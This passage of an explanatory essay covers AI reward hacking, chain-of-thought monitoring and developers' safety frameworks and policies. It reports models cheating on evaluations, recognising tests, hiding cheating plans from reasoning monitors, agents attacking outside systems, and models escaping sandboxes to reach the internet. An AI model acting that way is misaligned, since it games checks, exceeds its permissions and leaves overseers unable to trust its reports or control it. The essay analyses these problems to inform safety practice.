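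When no grader was apparent, or when misbehaviour earned nothing, the model appeared aligned. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or to sabotage research. This narrow pattern limits the damage but also makes the problem hard to find, because ordinary alignment tests revealed little. The experiment deliberately left out Anthropic's usual efforts to prevent cheating, so it shows what could happen without them and doesn't describe the company's products.

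Something similar may have contributed to the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack grew out of agents' efforts to fool a benchmark's automatic scorer.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

Capability alone doesn't predict how often a model cheats. In the chess experiment, the more capable o3 hacked far more often than the older o1-preview, which tried to hack in 36 percent of its runs. More recent comparisons between models from the same company show the opposite pattern. In Gray Swan's tests, Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5 percent of impossible programming problems, compared with 45.0 percent for the earlier Opus 4.6. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra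 received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined, across several developers, sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The rate of cheating showed no clear trend with capability, and AISI thinks the details of training matter more. That fits the other results, since a developer that works harder to prevent cheating can lower the rate even as its models become more capable. It also means nobody should expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

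A lower rate of cheating doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose a new model cheats on 4 percent of tasks instead of 14 percent, but does work in which an undetected cheat causes five times as much harm. The expected harm per task rises by about 43 percent. More capable models may also hide their cheating better. Anthropic says that its pre-release checks did not reveal the misalignment behind its models' unauthorised attacks, and that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance.

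A model may also score well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than Sol but recognised much more often that it was being evaluated. Futurum's analysts judge that Astra behaves better on published tests and is harder to audit through its written reasoning.

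### The cost of readable reasoning

A monitor can search a reasoning model's written working for plans to cheat. If a developer penalises such plans in training, the model can still cheat without writing them down, because the penalty applies to what it writes.

Suppose a program gives 1 point for passing a test, and the developer takes away 1 point whenever the monitor flags the reasoning. On a hard task where honest work passes 30 percent of the time, the model can expect these rewards:

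| Behaviour | Expected reward |
| --- | --- |
| Honest work | 0.3 |
| Cheating, with the plan written out | 0 |
| Cheating, with no plan the monitor can recognise | 1 |

Training will favour the behaviour in the last row if the model ever tries it. The monitor then stops flagging the cheating, which continues, and the developer loses the evidence that would have revealed it. This is Goodhart's law applied to the monitor. Less direct pressure, such as a reward for short reasoning, may have the same effect by leading the model to leave out steps.

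Some developers therefore keep the written reasoning out of the reward. They give up a direct way to make the text shorter, more polite or safe to show to customers, and may need a second model to summarise it. They may also choose a model whose reasoning is longer but easier to read. If that model needs 1,300 tokens for an answer that a terser one produces in 1,000, every answer costs about 30 percent more and takes longer. A rival that uses the terser model will have a faster product, and its customers will see no difference in the answers.

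Even readable text is incomplete evidence of cheating, since AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it writes, rarely wrote anything about the actions involved. Other models considered whether an action would be cheating and took it anyway. When AISI later asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. A monitor therefore has to check actions as well as reasoning, which requires more computation.

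### Remedies and what they cost

Combining several measures makes a flaw in any one of them harder to exploit, but the method of combining them matters. OpenAI had several reward signals in April 2025, and adding another made the model worse. In the invented example, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 14 when the two scores have equal weight. If each answer instead gets the lower of its two scores, the frank answer wins by 6 to 5. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which cautious scoring of this kind reduced over-optimisation. It also penalises unusual good answers that only one measure recognises, and running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. The benefit shrinks if the models share a flaw. If three reward models each independently overrate a bad answer 10 percent of the time, all three do so in only one case in 1,000. But if all three learnt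 from the same users, who liked flattery, they may nearly always overrate the same bad answers.

A held-out test contains questions that the developer never uses in training. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training. The developer gives up training examples that could have improved the model, and outsiders can't check whether the questions are good. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because choosing the version with the best score is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will on average be about 3.7 points too high. Using a fresh test for the final check removes that error, but writing one takes extra work.

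Stopping early limits the damage from a flawed proxy and saves computation. On the curve with a = 1 and b = 0.1, stopping at d = 3 gives a true reward of 2.1, or 84 percent of the maximum. Continuing to d = 7 gives the same reward after much more optimisation. The proxy's score keeps rising after the true reward peaks, so finding the peak requires regular ratings from a source the developer trusts. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model worked much like stopping early and did not produce a better model at the same distance. They calculate that collecting new ratings and retraining the reward model several times during optimisation should help more, though each round adds expense and delay.

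Developers can also repair the training tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic found less biased reasoning in its newer models and thinks updated training tasks were responsible, though it could not identify a single root cause for the unauthorised attacks. Repairs take engineers' time, and dropping a faulty task sacrifices whatever useful skill it taught.

Human review can catch problems that nobody has written a test for, and OpenAI's uneasy testers nearly caught one this way. It is also slow. AISI reads the records behind its published capability results by hand and says this delays the results. Sometimes cheating still spoils the result, as it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reviewers can save time by using an automatic monitor to select which records to read, but they will then miss any cheating that the monitor misses. Reading a random sample of the remaining records would show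 how often that happens.

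## How organisations weigh the four goals

After releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI promised a stricter launch rule that would block a model for bad behaviour even if users liked it. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates AI has to choose rules like this, and several developers have since rewritten theirs.

### Four decision rules

In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues compare five ways of handling conflicts between goals, from rudimentary to complex. They think none is likely to suit every organisation. They advise developers to look for conflicts early, decide how much each goal matters, and write down the reasons for each trade-off.

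Most of what AI developers and governments do fits a simpler division into four rules. An organisation can set a fixed limit in advance and release nothing that exceeds it, as in the ε-constraint method. It can weigh benefits and risks case by case, which resembles a weighted sum with unwritten weights. It can compare itself with its rivals and accept risks that their products already impose. Or it can give one goal priority and consider the others afterwards.

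These rules can lead to different choices among the same designs. In the invented example at the start, design A completes 92 percent of tasks, lets through 30 percent of attacks and needs two weeks of testing. Design B completes 85 percent of tasks, lets through 18 percent of attacks and needs four weeks. Design C completes 80 percent of tasks, lets through 4 percent of attacks and needs six weeks.

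| Rule | How an organisation might apply it | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit | At most 10% of attacks may succeed | C |
| Case-by-case weighing | A hospital considers an attack as bad as a failed task, and a game studio considers it a third as bad | C for the hospital, A for the studio |
| Comparison with rivals | No more successful attacks than a rival's 20%, then the most tasks completed | B |
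| Priority for speed | The fewest weeks of testing | A |

Outsiders can check a fixed limit most easily, but somebody has to choose the number before knowing much about the system. An organisation that weighs each case separately can take new facts into account, but outsiders can't easily tell a careful judgement from a convenient one. An organisation that gives speed strict priority would choose the fastest design even if another needed only one more day of testing.

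Whether a product passes the comparison rule depends on what other companies do. If the rival switched to a product that let through 30 percent of attacks, A would become acceptable without having improved. The rule can also hide shared responsibility. Suppose five developers all offer a model that gives the same dangerous help. Each can truthfully claim that its own model adds almost no risk, because attackers would use another if it were withdrawn, even though the five together are responsible for all of the risk.

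### What the safety frameworks promise

Many developers publish their rules in a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests and some form of internal and external oversight. The details differ a great deal from one framework to another.

The next table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) with four other frameworks from 2025: Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI. The publishers of these four may have changed them since then.

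| Developer and version | What triggers safeguards | Who decides | If a rival moves first | Loosened or tightened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with chemical or biological weapons, AI with access to sensitive assets, automated research | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, added regular risk reports |
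| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | May adjust safeguards under three conditions | Added the rule on rivals, stopped tracking persuasion, defined thresholds more clearly |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical levels of ability in weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Internal governance bodies | Adoption of some measures may depend on others adopting them | Added manipulation and reviews of some internal uses |
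| Meta, February 2025 | Ability to "uniquely" enable a listed catastrophe | Senior leaders | A model may no longer count as unique | First version |
| xAI, August 2025 | Scores on set tests | Staff assigned to each risk | Test limits do not refer to rivals | Replaced a draft, about three months later than promised |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, July 2025 | "Yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk | The developer's own governance | Lines do not refer to rivals | First version |

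A fixed limit can still be lax. xAI set a fairly demanding standard for restricted requests, releasing a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of them. But its limit on dishonesty allowed a model to lie in just under half of the cases in MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict what they believe. Shanghai AI Laboratory pairs its red lines with the "AI-45° Law", a general principle that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. Whether they do depends on the units someone chooses to measure each.

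Companies can also set very different limits for the same danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress, while OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement includes progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the earlier pace, which is close to Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's, even allowing for their different baselines.

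OpenAI's rule on rivals lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer. But the more dangerous the rival's model is, the easier it is to meet the condition on overall risk, as in the example of the five developers.

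*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's sections on safeguards for not setting a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" severe risks, and its internal safety group has to interpret that phrase. A framework that appears to set fixed limits can therefore leave much of the decision to case-by-case weighing.

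### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was the clearest example of a fixed limit. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

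Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations alone. It attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

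The two sets of measures differ widely for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that its theft or misuse would not help anyone, even teams backed by leading states, cause a catastrophe. It expects this to require roughly SL4 on RAND's scale of model weight security. Anthropic's own commitments include ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments and external review, but no particular security level.

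Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no rival will soon follow, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also wait if all rivals with such models can make that case and Anthropic's safety is worse than theirs. These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which may be the most likely situation because leading US developers are usually only a few months apart.

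The reasoning behind the change is sound but incomplete. A pause by one company does little good if its rivals neither pause nor take similar care, which is also Amodei's argument against stopping altogether. But if every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, none would have to act first in a close race. An unconditional pledge gives rivals and lawmakers something to rely on before anyone else has agreed. Anthropic hopes to keep some of that influence by setting an example and advocating regulation, but these are weaker tools than an unconditional pledge.

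The revision also made some rules stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, normally approved by its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already impose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must also approve. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This partly addresses the problem of the five developers, since each would at least have to report the shared danger.

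Four more versions followed by July. In April, Anthropic added that it would strongly consider pausing even where its competitive promises did not apply, and it gave the trust power to approve the external reviewers. Some changes are harder to classify, such as the one to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, which now requires less damage but a more capable model. In February, the threshold covered AI that significantly helped a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered AI that can replace scarce experts in developing weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

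The July version also specifies what counts as a doubling of progress. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, or a factor of 81 (9 × 9). But Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if progress were steady or slowing, even if it estimated that AI was making progress dramatically faster than it would be without AI. This narrows the trigger, because human research could be getting harder while AI does more and more of the work, with no unusual change in the overall pace.

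Anthropic also sets itself public safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met one in October 2026, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and judged it at least as good as its outside bounty hunters at attacking its biological weapons filters. Public goals with dates are easier to check than general promises, though here the company chose the goal and judged the result itself.

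### What law and standards require

GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The resulting laws generally require developers to write down their limits but let developers decide much of what those limits are.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful general-purpose models. A company that signs must assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must define in advance which risks it will accept, and must not proceed if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It must also protect its models' weights, at least against insiders and non-state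 attackers. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and tell the state about risks from their internal use of models. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

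SB 53 sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A developer can loosen its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes breaking promises riskier, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. Its effect also depends on which document it covers. Anthropic writes that it handles legal requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI does much the same with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and EU law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. A company could therefore break a promise in its better-known policy without necessarily breaking the law, although SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

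The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves even more to the organisation. Its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety, security, reliability, privacy and fairness. NIST writes that these qualities usually involve trade-offs and that the importance of each depends on the setting. For example, protecting privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. NIST doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate, but it says that when a system presents unacceptable risks, such as imminent severe harm, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them.

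It is reasonable for organisations to weigh the goals differently depending on context. A hospital and a game studio should not have to give up the same number of completed tasks to prevent an attack. The harder cases are those where the risk falls on people outside the organisation, such as the risk of a biological attack, because the developer has no special claim to decide how much of that risk others should bear.

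### What developers did in 2026

Outsiders often have only a developer's own account of what it did. In August, they could use OpenAI's announcements to compare its conduct with its written rules.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced stricter controls and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet them.

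The pause covered later that month in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) was also narrower than the title suggests. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller-scale training and tests continued. Many other tasks involving Astra also remained paused until they met the new security requirements, and OpenAI prioritised safety and alignment work in the move.

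Whether OpenAI kept its rule depends on how one reads it. The company had found only that Astra might have reached the Critical level, and it could argue that its new controls were the safeguards the framework required. But the framework had not specified those safeguards in advance, so outsiders had no standard to check them against. OpenAI replaced a general halt with case-by-case decisions about which work was safe enough to continue. That was probably better for safety research than stopping everything, but it was less than a plain reading of the framework would suggest.

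Even so, OpenAI reported that the pause came at great cost and delayed frontier research. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors that need little computation inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more, much like the cascade in Anthropic's filters. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computation as the model activity it checks. Anthropic's filters on public traffic add about 1 percent, though they look for a narrower range of problems.

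OpenAI had to stop training again in September, after an internal research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning resumed on 1 October without internet access. OpenAI had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models to attack its own defences. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. METR and Redwood Research reported further vulnerabilities, which is better evidence about OpenAI's safeguards than the company's account alone.

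OpenAI now wants to document risks before training as well as before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational, so failing to meet it wouldn't yet stop a run.

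Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also paused some training. Its conduct in November went beyond its written promises. On 10 November it announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the documentation concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

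Meeting the threshold triggers the promises about rivals and requires an external review if Anthropic removes important information from the public version of its risk report. It does not by itself require the company to stop, but Anthropic still delayed its next pretraining run and paused general releases of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can thus be more cautious than its rules require, but it can also reverse that extra caution without breaking a promise.

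### Safeguards inside the companies

Customers usually get a model with filters and monitoring, but a developer's own staff may use it without them. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a briefing at which Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, said that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but he did not name any.

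The companies' own statements support part of this. OpenAI acknowledged that it deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they gained access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI also admitted in August that its monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools.

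But these statements mostly concern tests and training. OpenAI said it was already monitoring its internal coding agents and long-running sessions. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of internal use, sandboxes, and classifiers that block some actions. The evidence shows serious gaps, especially in testing, but it doesn't show that staff generally use models without safeguards.

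Some of the gaps come from a reasonable aim. Under OpenAI's framework, testers are meant to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals would hide what an attacker could get it to do. This justifies removing refusals and misuse filters during a test, but not ending monitoring of the agent or giving it a route to the open internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, assigns different safeguards to each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse once customers have access.

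### The Department of War memo

The US Department of War, by contrast, puts speed ahead of alignment. In the memo of 9 January 2026 that also asked for tests of objectivity, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". He wants the department to be using the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them.

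The Department of War memo gives military reasons for moving quickly. Hegseth expects AI to transform warfare within a decade and sees its development as a race that will continue for the foreseeable future. In such a race, the side that tries out new tools and learns from them fastest would have the advantage, and relying on months-old models would leave US forces behind. He therefore wants user feedback within days, and officials must approach questions of risk "as if we were at war". He has also created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

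This reasoning is partly persuasive, because new models are often safer as well as more capable. In Gray Swan's tests, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often than the older Opus 5, so a department that kept Opus 5 would have had the less faithful model. The 30 days also begin at public release, which gives other customers time to find some faults. OpenAI noticed the GPT-4o update's flattery within two days.

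But 30 days is half the time it took one GPT-4 tester to see some of that model's dangerous abilities emerge. The right amount of testing also depends on the task. Suppose a new model would save staff 1,000 hours a day, and another 30 days of testing would lower the chance of a serious failure from 5 to 1 percent. Waiting costs 30,000 hours, so immediate use is better only if a failure would cost less than

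30,000 / (0.05 − 0.01) = 750,000 hours

A tool that summarises meetings would easily meet that condition. The memo also covers agents for battle management, up to "kill chain execution". A failure there could kill civilians or soldiers, which is a harm that can't be measured in staff hours. Hegseth applies his judgement to military AI in general, so it can be right for both uses only if battle-management agents are already very reliably aligned.

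The memo also instructed that contracts for AI services should allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, which made Anthropic its most prominent opponent. In February 2026 Amodei refused to drop the company's restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He argued that such surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that current AI is not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. The department replied that it did not intend to use AI in those ways, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It then moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

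The two sides disagreed about authority as well as reliability. Elected governments have a better claim than companies to decide what their armed forces do, but that doesn't make a model reliable, and a developer may know more than its customer about where the model fails. The law may also lag behind what AI makes possible. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the department has followed its own rule, because the monthly reports on speed and impact required by the memo go to senior officials, not to the public.

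### What practitioners report

In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues sent 50 statements about good practice to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and other organisations, and 51 replied. About 98 percent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, allow outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to break the model's defences. The statements did not specify trade-offs such as delays to release, so an expert who supports outside audits may accept a delay of one week but not three months.

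For *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2023), Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues interviewed scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about how their work related to the government's eight principles for AI. Participants described conflicts between the principles, for instance when protecting people's privacy made a system less accurate. Commercial pressure to launch products is weaker at a public research agency like theirs than at a technology company.

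For *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations, of which 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine-learning systems. These organisations hardly knew how to secure their systems, so they were not consciously giving up security for another goal. The study predates modern chatbots, and large developers now have far more security staff, but an ordinary company that connects an AI agent to its email may be in a similar position.

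Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found more direct evidence of the conflict with speed. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, they interviewed 25 people responsible for AI ethics at technology companies. These employees struggled to get attention for ethical problems because work revolved around product launches. Their companies rewarded progress on numerical targets, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships these employees needed to influence product teams.

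Interviews with small groups of volunteers found that daily practice did not match official policies, and that people who raised concerns took a personal risk. Such samples can't show how common these problems are, and the interviews predate the current frameworks. Some later rules address the personal risk. Anthropic promises anonymous reporting of breaches and protection from retaliation, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, but neither gives an employee the power to postpone a launch.
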